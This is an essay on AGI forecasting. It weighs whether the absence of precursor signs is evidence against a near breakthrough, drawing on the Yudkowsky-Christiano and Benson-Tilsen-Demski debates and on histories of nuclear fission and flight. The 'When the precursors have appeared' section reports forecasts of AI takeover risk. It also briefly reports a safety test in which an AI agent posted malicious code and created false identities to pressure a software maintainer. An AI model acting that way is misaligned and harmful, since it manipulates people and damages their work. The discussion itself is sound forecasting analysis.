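Suppose a forecaster gives a locomotive a 5% chance of appearing within a year. She thinks there is a 99% chance that a working engine already exists if a locomotive is that close, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Finding no engine lowers her forecast to about 0.1%, while finding one raises it only to about 9%. The absence of a precursor that is necessary but may come decades early is therefore much more informative than its presence.

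Yudkowsky's idea of AGI is more like a single locomotive with a part missing. Workers can push it along at walking pace, and once they fit the part it accelerates to full speed. No stage of assembly produces a locomotive with a fifth of the final top speed. The history of steam engines was different, because people built and sold many inferior machines first. A new AI method resembles the single locomotive if its incomplete versions do nothing useful, and the history of steam engines if they do.

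### Precursors that exist without mattering

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online, Yudkowsky agreed that people will always be able to look back and find an earlier system that resembled the final one. He denied that this system must come early enough, or do enough, to matter. He said that an hour before a nuclear pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, there was a pile that was almost capable of one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed of the final plane.

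Yudkowsky used nuclear physics to explain how a small change in a design can greatly change the result. In a nuclear pile, the number of neutrons in each generation equals the previous generation's number times a multiplication factor. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 0.005% of the original number, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22,000 times the original number. He thinks that an AI working on its own design could cross a similar threshold, and that the version just before the threshold would look unimpressive.

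He also argued that having most of the ideas doesn't produce most of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls human "brain tech", but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Even a capable precursor might change little, because regulators can delay its use. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't help patients much if approval takes years.

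Christiano had answered the point about chimpanzees in his essay by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting them for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he argued that they should find such changes early. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce much more general ability. He is right that such changes are possible, but it doesn't follow that developers would overlook the useful intermediate stages.

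Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the timescales of animal evolution and AI. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, after most of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution had passed. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The post calls the comparison forced, but it illustrates that a long series of intermediate stages might last only a short time.

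The two men also disagreed about how evenly money and effort are spread. Christiano thought AlphaGo's playing strength jumped because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected few such jumps once an industry had invested trillions of dollars, because someone would already have taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky answered that new technologies often come from a thinly funded part of a large field, as with the first nuclear pile and bomb, which were a small part of all military research.

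This is Yudkowsky's best reply for the case of a single new idea. Large investment in AI as a whole makes precursors of a particular breakthrough likely only if some of it goes towards that breakthrough. Few people are working on Byrnes's brain-like learning method, for example, and it might do nothing valuable until late in its development. Christiano's argument gives much less reason to expect visible precursors of a method like that than of a better version of a popular product.

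Christiano argued that an AI able to improve itself explosively within a day would come years after one able to do so in a month, and that the earlier system would already have set off the explosion. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then perhaps double it again in six months and again three months after that. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they add up to only 24 months, so even a gradual takeoff might give only about two years' notice.

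Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions to bet on. Christiano expected Codex, an early OpenAI coding model that he considered almost useless, to improve steadily. He guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would put it at most at about $320 million by 2026. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a huge leap in two years.

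Coding assistants went through a long series of usable versions, as Christiano expected, but the market for them grew much faster than his figure implied. He deserves more credit than Yudkowsky because he predicted these precursors, while Yudkowsky's view allowed for almost any outcome.

Yudkowsky also asked whether transformers had caused an interesting jump in graphs of AI progress. Christiano said "not really", because he thought they had helped significantly, but not hugely compared with making models larger. On his view, new ideas seldom cause a sharp rise in what AI can do. That lowers the starting probability of a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't make the absence of warning signs stronger evidence against one.

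### Whether AGI is an exception

Large jumps in measured trends are rare in technology, so anyone who expects one from AGI needs a reason to treat it as an exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven possible reasons and finds none of them convincing, though it calls the question open.

One of these reasons is that intelligence might rest on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would produce a huge advance in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and if very simple inventions often caused jumps. Byrnes's argument from the human cortex supports the first condition but does little to support the second.

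Steady technical progress could also cross a threshold at which its value suddenly rises, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts gives the example of guns that fire at 100 metres per second and would become a hundred times more useful at 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. The speed of guns might then jump without a jump in their value for money, because the faster gun would also cost far more.

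This is a good argument when people can see the threshold in advance. Their spending to reach it would itself be a warning sign, often an easy one to see. But if nobody knows how valuable an idea would be, nobody will spend heavily to reach it.

AI Impacts also considers whether the ease of copying software would cause a jump. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at once, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it doesn't explain why the first copy would be so much better than its predecessor. AI is also unlikely to overtake people all at once, because people differ in skill and machines match people better on some tasks than on others.

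The hardest case for AI Impacts is a technology that creates a new measure, such as the distance flown by aeroplanes, which was zero until the first flight. Such measures have no earlier trend, so AI Impacts excludes them from its claim that jumps are rare. It argues that an important new technology would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

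That is probably right, but it supports only a limited conclusion about precursors. A broad measure can rise smoothly even when each new idea behind it appears without a weaker version first. For example, the speed of travel could rise steadily from trains to cars to aeroplanes, but no one could predict the aeroplane from that trend alone. Someone who accepts that AI as a whole progresses gradually has good reason to doubt that a huge jump will come from nowhere, but less reason to expect a specific sign of each new idea.

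### Choosing the signs in advance

People who expect precursors can make their view easier to test by listing them beforehand. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for doing this, which looks for milestones that would make many further advances possible. It calls these milestones canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

Their method begins by asking experts what current systems can't do and turning each limitation into a milestone. They recommend asking each expert about their own work. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. The experts then draw a causal map in which an arrow from A to B means progress on A would allow progress on B. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck for something important.

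Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They took the milestones from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science and neuroscience, but drew the map themselves. They described it as far from definitive and suggested three canaries:

- representations that separate the parts of an input and let a system recombine them, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation
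- flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge, reuse it and revise it, which they thought would allow continual learning
- the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions

It is hard to say which of these AI had achieved by late 2026, because none had a defined threshold for success. Language models handle grammar well, reason about people's intentions and prove difficult theorems, which are abilities the first canary was meant to make possible. Researchers still disagree about whether the models represent things in the required way. Either AI passed the milestone without any clear moment of success, or the map was wrong and AI can gain these abilities without passing it. Systems can also save notes and use them later, which is part of flexible memory, but continual learning is a harder standard to meet.

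Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, published a more concrete list of warning signs, which he called canaries, in MIT Technology Review in 2020. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises it. The signs were AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that one of Yudkowsky's panellists had chosen. Etzioni thought there would be ample time to prepare after one of these signs appeared, but that it would be too late if people waited until AI passed the full Turing test.

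By late 2026, AI had reached all four at least in part:

| Etzioni's canary | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | AI agents design and run many machine-learning experiments, though people still set most of the overall goals |
| Fully self-driving cars | Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but not everywhere or in all conditions |
| AI doctors | AI outperforms physicians on some difficult simulated cases, but treats patients without a doctor only in narrow settings |
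| Limited Turing tests | Language models solve Winograd schemas |

None of these produced general agreement that AGI was close. Language models were already scoring about 90% on variants of the Winograd schemas in 2019, the year before Etzioni's article. Researchers at his own institute suspected that the models were exploiting flaws in the puzzles and built a harder set. That was sensible, but it meant that models could pass the test without anyone treating it as a warning.

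Self-driving cars and AI doctors have a different problem as warning signs of technical progress, because their arrival also depends on regulators. In 2021, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a company's technology could both drive a car and end the world, but regulators were due to approve the car several years after the world had ended.

The bigger weakness of both lists is that they cover only known routes. Experts can name the limits of current methods and guess what would overcome them, but they can't list the stages of a method that nobody has thought of. Suppose that if X is imminent, there is a 30% chance it will come by an unlisted route and show none of the listed signs. Even if X on a known route always shows at least one listed sign, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, seeing no signs can lower a 5% forecast only to about 1.6%. Adding detail to the list won't lower the forecast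 further unless it covers more of the possible routes.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their map would need revision, and that a canary might lead to later milestones too quickly to leave much time. They still prefer an explicit map to each researcher's private guess. This seems right, because people can check a written map against events. Anyone using one should also estimate how likely a breakthrough is to come by a route the map leaves out.

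### When the precursors have appeared

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to 12 months (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them.

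In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Mowshowitz's summary (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if they press ahead as fast as possible.

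These forecasts don't contradict Christiano's expectation that weaker systems would come first, because he thinks they have now arrived. Gibbs (2026) quotes him in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* as saying that recent events are roughly what people might expect to see "shortly before something really bad would happen". One event he discussed was a safety test in which an AI agent posted malicious code and created false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer.

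Another possible precursor is closer to what Christiano described in 2021. Patel's interview covers a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that AI progress had doubled. If this refers to the pace of research and AI caused the change, it is the sign Christiano said would come before a much faster takeoff. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's findings led many people to reconsider their forecasts, although many sceptics remained. Neither Etzioni's list nor the three canaries included a change in the speed of research.

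By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who treats the absence of warning signs as strong evidence against an imminent breakthrough has to raise their forecast a lot when signs appear. So we should expect a high forecast in 2026 from someone who would have been reassured by their absence but now sees them.

Christiano's original output test may nevertheless fail. World output was still growing by only a few per cent a year in 2026. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon made output double within a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance even while defending the gradual view. The precursors he now points to appeared in AI research and in the behaviour of AI systems before they had much effect on economic growth.

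People who agree that AGI is near can also disagree about how quickly the world will change afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think AI will take a long time to transform the physical world. They could see precursors arrive without concluding that an overwhelming change is close.

General progress doesn't show that any particular idea is about to arrive, so the absence of precursors for X is still evidence against X arriving soon. But that evidence counts for less if research is speeding up. If a weaker version of X would once have appeared two years before the full one, research at four times the speed would reduce the gap to six months. If X arrives within the year, and is equally likely to arrive at any time in it, even an observer certain to notice the weaker version would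 have a 50% chance of seeing nothing today. With a 5% false-alarm rate, seeing nothing would lower a 5% forecast of X arriving within the year only to about 2.7%. With the old two-year gap, it would have ruled X out for the year.

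## The view that missing ideas show the breakthrough is far off

Christiano gives a reason to look for weaker versions of an advance. Other people think AGI is distant because it requires several ideas that researchers don't have yet, and they expect finding those ideas to take a long time. Their reason doesn't depend on whether weaker versions have been found, and they could hold this view even if every new idea arrived without warning.

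The two arguments use different evidence. In the earlier example of training models on a thousandth of the data, someone who expects precursors looks for a partial success, while someone who thinks an idea is missing studies why today's models need so much data and concludes that nobody knows how to reduce that need. That judgement affects the starting probability of a breakthrough, before anyone considers the absence of signs.

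Some sceptics combine the two arguments and say that AGI is probably decades away because it needs deep scientific discoveries and nothing suggests that anyone is about to make them. The second reason is an argument from silence, and a weak one for most observers, as the example of the researcher who feels stuck showed. Nearly all the support for a distant date therefore has to come from the claim that AGI needs deep discoveries.

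### Seeing no obstacle is not a design

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on reducing the risk from AGI, defended that claim in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He expects people to make AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence. Those we already have include probability distributions, search, and gradient descent, which improves a model through many small corrections. He thinks such ideas come mostly from a few exceptional thinkers, and that many must come in sequence because each depends on earlier ones. He also thinks some of the necessary ideas are still missing, though he says he doesn't hold this very strongly.

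Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years or so, and a 40 to 45% chance in the 45 years after that. His median estimate was about 2075. He disliked giving numbers, and wrote that he had "almost no idea" how much more understanding AGI would take.

His estimate comes to between 0.2% and 1% a year if it is spread evenly over the early period. A forecaster who starts at 1% and applies the likelihood ratio of 0.63 from the first worked example ends at about 0.6%. Her forecast was already low because she judged that ideas were missing, and the absence of signs lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

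Much of Benson-Tilsen's essay responds to people who say that the old obstacles to AGI are gone, so it could happen at any time. He replies that a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nobody can see why it wouldn't, and that somebody has to do the engineering. He accepts that seeing no obstacle is a good reason for confidence when a designer has built many similar things before, but nobody has built anything like AGI.

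This is a good reply. It applies the usual objection to arguments from silence to the other side. Seeing no obstacles to AGI is only weak evidence that there are none, unless the person looking would probably have noticed them if they existed.

The comparison with bridges is less convincing as a reason to think AGI is far off. Engineers specify a bridge in detail, whereas training an AI model often produces abilities that nobody designed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that animal breeders also succeed without understanding how their animals work. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders select among animals that evolution has already optimised, while AI developers have no comparable stock of minds to draw on. That is true, but developers do start with an enormous amount of human writing to train models on.

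He gives a similar answer to people who say that AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or the self-play that AlphaZero used. Evolution and children at play also use something like self-play, but in a much richer form, so having one version of an idea doesn't mean having the most powerful one. A paper whose title matches an item on a list of missing ideas is therefore not enough reason to cross that item off.

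Benson-Tilsen also discusses an argument from Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. Shulman said that developers were increasing computing power about four times as fast as they had for most of AI's history, so the chance of AGI in any given year was unusually high. Benson-Tilsen replied that the argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing, and that the supply of original thinking about intelligence was growing much more slowly. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2023 because AI systems do a growing share of AI research, although it is unclear how much of that share is original thinking.

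### Two changes of method

In 2025, Benson-Tilsen debated AI safety researcher Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski initially gave a 50 to 60% chance that AI much more capable than people would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the leading laboratories' work would lead to AGI by then.

They agreed about many of the facts. Both thought language models did badly on new problems and needed far more data than people do. Demski had found that a model could teach him category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, like an interactive textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way.

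Benson-Tilsen took these failures to show that the models' abilities came mostly from distilling what people had written, and that they had little ability to form new concepts themselves. He said children mostly develop the concept of a chair on their own and then learn the word for it. Demski thought the models were already slightly creative, and suspected that larger models and better training would fix much of the rest.

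Demski's best evidence was that laboratories had twice changed their method when the old one was nearing its limit. Early language models only imitated human text, so at best they could do what people had written a lot about. With ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human judgements of the model's answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In September 2024, it released models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. The limit then became what a computer can test, which for some tasks is far beyond human ability.

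This is a serious problem for anyone who infers "AGI is far off" directly from "present methods aren't enough". A sceptic in 2021 could have said correctly that imitating text wasn't enough, but would have been wrong to infer that the next idea was decades away. Demski himself gave superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by July 2030 if developers only made training runs larger until then. So both men thought new ideas were probably necessary, and disagreed mainly about how quickly people would find them.

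Benson-Tilsen answered with a comparison to horse-drawn carriages. If the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled three times, from one to eight, it would be a mistake to expect a horse-drawn carriage to pull a skyscraper soon. People did build much more powerful vehicles, but they needed several other technologies first. He accepted that laboratories would discover more, but said that a forecast of "a few years" requires evidence that they are close and working on the right things.

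He is right that we can't tell from two changes of method how many more AGI requires. The changes are some evidence of how often useful ideas arrive, but the two men were counting different things. Demski counted about one important change every two years. Benson-Tilsen had in mind ideas of a kind that most researchers never have, and by that standard the laboratories may have had none since 2021.

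He also argued that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, which a computer doesn't contain by default, and that there is no strong evidence that people already have most of them. He concluded that forecasters should be fairly uncertain about when AGI will come, and should therefore spread their probability over a long period.

The last step is the weakest, because there is more than one way to be uncertain. Suppose AGI will certainly arrive within 128 years. If every year is equally likely, it has about a 6% chance of arriving in the next eight. But a forecaster might think it equally likely to take one to two years, two to four, four to eight, and so on up to 128, which gives a 43% chance within eight years. Both forecasts are compatible with not knowing when AGI will arrive, so ignorance alone can't show that it is distant.

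Another objection came from an audience member, who said that Demski suggested a fix for each weakness of language models that Benson-Tilsen named, but should have expected further weaknesses that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again. He also thought AI could speed up this process. Several generations of students might take 30 years to build a professor's design for a thinking machine, and Demski asked what would happen if AI cut that to a few weeks.

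By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He reasoned that laboratories might have time for only one or two more changes of method before AI assistants greatly sped up research, and that growth in computing power would become hard to pay for after about 2028. He changed his estimate after asking how many more ideas his forecast required, not after learning of any new failure or missing sign. Asking this is a good exercise for anyone who expects AGI soon.

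### Climbing a slope or finding a new one

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes two possibilities in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. AI research might be mostly "hill climbing", in which researchers make small changes to existing designs and keep the ones that help. Or it might still need creative ideas of a kind that the whole field has perhaps once a decade. His examples include connectionism, the idea of replacing logical formulas with a network of simple connected units, which led to today's neural networks, and the idea that understanding something means being able to describe it very briefly.

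If hill climbing is enough, AI systems could soon do most of it, and progress could become extremely fast without any conceptual breakthrough. The absence of signs of a new idea would then be almost no evidence of when AGI will come. But if AGI needs rare ideas, faster programming won't help much. Ord thinks even instantaneous programming might not change the date a lot.

Ord doesn't claim to know which possibility is true. His median date for AI that could take over the world, and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress, is 2038. But he puts the chance within five years at about 20%, and the middle 80% of his probability runs from about three years to more than 100. He says he used to think AI was about one benchmark away from general ability, and now wonders whether there could be ten more. Machines mastered chess, Go and fluent language in turn, and each time they still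 lacked other abilities.

Ord draws a better conclusion from the missing ideas than the blunt sceptics do. He treats them as a reason to be unsure, and leaves a substantial chance that nothing important is missing. That chance can account for most of the probability in a short-term forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI needs no further ideas, and a 30% chance that it would then arrive within a year, must put the overall chance of AGI within a year at 3% or more, however many ideas she thinks it would otherwise need.

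### Counting ideas that nobody has had

The absence of one idea is weak evidence about when it will be found, for the reason Yudkowsky gave. The argument is stronger if AGI needs several ideas that must be found in sequence, because the last is then unlikely to be close. But that version of the argument requires some estimate of how many ideas are needed.

Yudkowsky also argued in his 2017 essay that people can't make this estimate until the puzzle is nearly complete. He expected that after the next breakthrough they still wouldn't know how many more they needed. Benson-Tilsen largely concedes this when he says he has almost no idea how much understanding is missing. His estimate of 3 to 10% therefore rests on a general sense that much work remains, rather than on a count of missing ideas.

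He may still have evidence, because failures on specific tasks can show that something is missing, even if they can't show how much. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI lacks a major idea. She picks a task that AI would have an 80% chance of failing if it lacked one, and a 20% chance if it didn't. A failure should raise her estimate to 80%, and a success should lower it to 20%.

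Benson-Tilsen says that when a language model does something impressive, we should conclude partly that AI is more general than we thought, and partly that the task required less general intelligence than we thought. The second conclusion lets him discount part of the success, which is reasonable, as it was for chess. But Demski worried that it makes it easy to keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet, which is another reason to name the tasks in advance.

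Several failures raised in the debate have since disappeared. Demski said that when he asked models to prove new theorems, the proofs usually contained a basic error, such as assuming the conclusion. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous open conjectures, often with computer-checked proofs.

A commenter on the debate thought the models' biggest weakness was acting over long periods, and said he would change his mind if they could do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. According to akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours, half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI systems completing software engineering (SWE) projects that would take people months or years. The commenter could still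 object that these results favour work that is easy to check. But the change was faster than even close observers expected. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Planned Obsolescence reported that its own mid-January forecast of this measure for the whole year already looked too cautious by early March.

Another of the commenter's examples, that Claude ran a vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would, held up longer. In July 2026, Ord still listed running a vending machine or a profitable café among the things AI couldn't do. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, also treats messy real-world work as a remaining gap, and covers experiments with AI managers in a real café and a real shop. Such failures may mean that an idea is missing, or only that developers can't cheaply give an AI enough practice at the task. Ord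 notes that an AI learning by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years. One was insightful science on their own, but it's now hard to deny that they have done this in mathematics. Another was inventing many mathematical concepts as interesting as those people invent. That prediction may still be holding, since Ord said in July that AI hadn't shown it could create new branches of mathematics, and its best-known results since then have mostly answered questions people had already asked.

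His remaining prediction was that models wouldn't match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. Ord said in July 2026 that the amount of data models need hadn't fallen much, so this is probably the clearest case of a missing idea that someone named beforehand.

The two debaters interpreted the results of the BabyLM Challenge differently. In this competition, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Demski was impressed that some reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, because he had thought the design of such models made this impossible. He concluded that laboratories could close much of the gap if they tried. Benson-Tilsen responded that GPT-2 is far worse than a modern model. Both points are correct. The results weaken the case that language models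 can never learn efficiently, but they don't show whether the missing method is one year away or thirty.

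## How breakthroughs have appeared in science and technology

Nobody can yet say how far off an undiscovered idea in AI is. We know when past breakthroughs happened, so we can check which signs existed, who could see them, who read them correctly, and how long before the event. Writers on AI mostly draw on the same few stories from physics and aviation, and they often make them tidier than the first-hand accounts.

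### Nuclear energy

At a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford reviewed 25 years of work on transforming atoms. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), The Times reported the next day that he had said anyone who looked for a source of power in these transformations "was talking moonshine". Nature's report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has almost the same phrase, so the quotation is reliable, but his meaning is less clear.

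Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so few protons reached a nucleus, and the method used far more energy than it released. Backreaction considers the remark reasonable in that context. But Rutherford's biographer also recorded a broader forecast, that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The historian John Jenkin suspects that Rutherford privately saw how neutrons might release the energy, but played down the prospect in public because he dreaded the weapons that would follow.

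Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, was in London when he read about the speech. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that the report set him thinking as he walked through the city. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. As he crossed Southampton Row, he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. One splitting atom would lead to two, then four, and after 80 doublings about a million billion billion atoms would be splitting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard gave no date for the idea, though popular versions often place it on the morning after Rutherford's speech.

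Leo Szilard had no idea which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He described the principle to two prominent physicists, G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, but neither was enthusiastic. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to find the £2,000 for this but couldn't. Szilard later spent two weeks on indium, which also failed. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent on the chain reaction, and suggested withdrawing it because he couldn't make the process work.

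That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on an experiment in which they had bombarded uranium with neutrons and unexpectedly found barium, an element with a little over half of uranium's mass. The uranium nucleus had split in two, a process physicists soon named fission. After pursuing the chain reaction for five years, Szilard gave it up within days of the discovery that made it possible.

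Szilard's lack of success had been weak evidence that no suitable element existed. If exactly one of the 92 elements would work, and each was equally likely, the chance that two tests would both fail was 90/92, so the failures should have lowered the odds by only about 2%. Szilard chose candidates that he thought promising, so his own odds could reasonably have fallen further. Still, nobody had carried out the £2,000 search that would have made a lack of positive results informative. When he and Walter Zinn tested uranium in New York on 3 March 1939, they saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Their neutron source relied on an effect that Szilard had demonstrated in 1934, so the search might well have found a suitable element years earlier.

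Physicists and chemists had also missed an early sign of fission. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had made elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack published an objection that year, suggesting that the nucleus might instead have broken into several large pieces. Other researchers ignored her suggestion and nobody tested it, though they unknowingly went on splitting uranium for more than four years. When Otto Frisch explained fission to Niels Bohr in January 1939, Bohr exclaimed that they had all been fools not to see it before.

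In the following weeks, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and lead to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", so he and Szilard went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him, he put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

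*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells the exchange accurately but moves to it almost directly from Szilard's 1933 idea, so a reader could miss that Fermi was answering a question about fission weeks after its discovery. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay describes Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That matches Fermi's 10% estimate that it was possible, but the emphasis is misleading. Even Szilard had given up on the idea two months earlier, so 10% from a sceptic was a large change. One success also doesn't show that 10% was too low, since one in ten such forecasts should come true.

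Testing whether fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction also took few resources. Suppose Fermi's 10% estimate came from a 20% chance that it does and a 50% chance that a chain reaction would then be practical. Seeing the neutrons in March would have raised his estimate to 50%, and a sensitive experiment that found none would have lowered it to zero. Three groups, in Paris and New York, published results showing the neutrons in March and April 1939, so any physicist could read about them. The first reactor achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, according to Herbert Anderson, who helped build it. By then wartime secrecy covered the work.

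People often merge two events in the history of nuclear energy, the discovery of fission and the first chain reaction. The discovery of fission surprised everyone, including the person who had most wanted something like it. The chain reaction came almost four years later, and specialists had strong, specific evidence for most of that time.

### Flight

Flying was once the "standard of impossibility," as Wilbur Wright put it in a 1909 deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. But by the end of 1896, anyone who followed the subject knew of real progress. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him that August, and in May the American scientist Samuel Langley had flown an unpiloted steam-powered model more than half a mile.

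These signs showed that flight was possible, but not when it would come. Langley spent the next seven years on a machine that could carry a pilot, and it fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903. Two days later, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later.

Wilbur Wright's own forecast, the best known in this story, survives in three versions. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes his written recollection that in 1901 he had predicted men would fly, but not "within our lifetime". His brother Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. The version usually quoted in the AI debate comes from a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, in which Wilbur confessed he had told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". All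 three are recollections, and the Paris audience had come to celebrate a man who had flown, which may have encouraged him to make the story neater. The brothers were certainly discouraged, but "fifty years" is too unreliable to treat as a measured forecast.

The Wright brothers were discouraged because their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes swung in the opposite direction when Wilbur tried to turn. Wilbur compared the glider with his calculations and considered the season a failure. Yet the same glider covered 389 feet on 8 August, and Octave Chanute, an engineer who had run his own gliding experiments, told them that nobody had ever achieved better results. Chanute was less close to the work than Wilbur, but he judged their progress better by comparing the glider with everybody else's.

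That autumn, the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes, and found that the figures they had relied on were wrong. Their 1902 glider had enough lift, and it turned under control once they gave it a movable rudder. They made hundreds of glides with it that September and October. They still needed an engine and propellers, which were hard to make, but it was much clearer how to make them. About 14 months before the first powered flight, someone who understood the 1902 glider had good reason to expect powered flight soon. Only the brothers, a few visitors and Chanute's correspondents were in a position to understand it.

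The public then missed the breakthrough itself. The longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905, the Wrights had a practical aeroplane that could circle for half an hour, but according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, they were still unknown to the press and the public. They then stopped flying until 1908 while they tried to sell the machine. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (January 1908), Wilbur complained that their real difficulty had been convincing army officials that an aeroplane could be practical. He wrote that French experimenters' failures had hurt the brothers more than their successes had, because each failure cast doubt on every aeroplane.

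The Henry Ford's *Caught on Camera* (2008) dates Wilbur Wright's first official public demonstration to 8 August 1908, near Le Mans. According to Dayton History Books, Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the Aero Club of France, came expecting him to fail. *He Flies* reports that Archdeacon admitted afterwards that people had for too long accused the Wright brothers of bluffing.

Goldberg's inference from the lack of news fails here, in what should have been an easy case. "If someone had already flown, I would have heard" was false for more than four years after 1903, and one of the people who got it wrong was an expert with every reason to keep up with the subject. Part of the explanation is that, after a long series of failed machines, people had learned to discount reports of successful ones.

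### Mathematics

A mathematician can do nearly all the work of a breakthrough alone, without building a prototype that others might notice. Mathematics is therefore the field where important ideas should be most likely to appear without warning.

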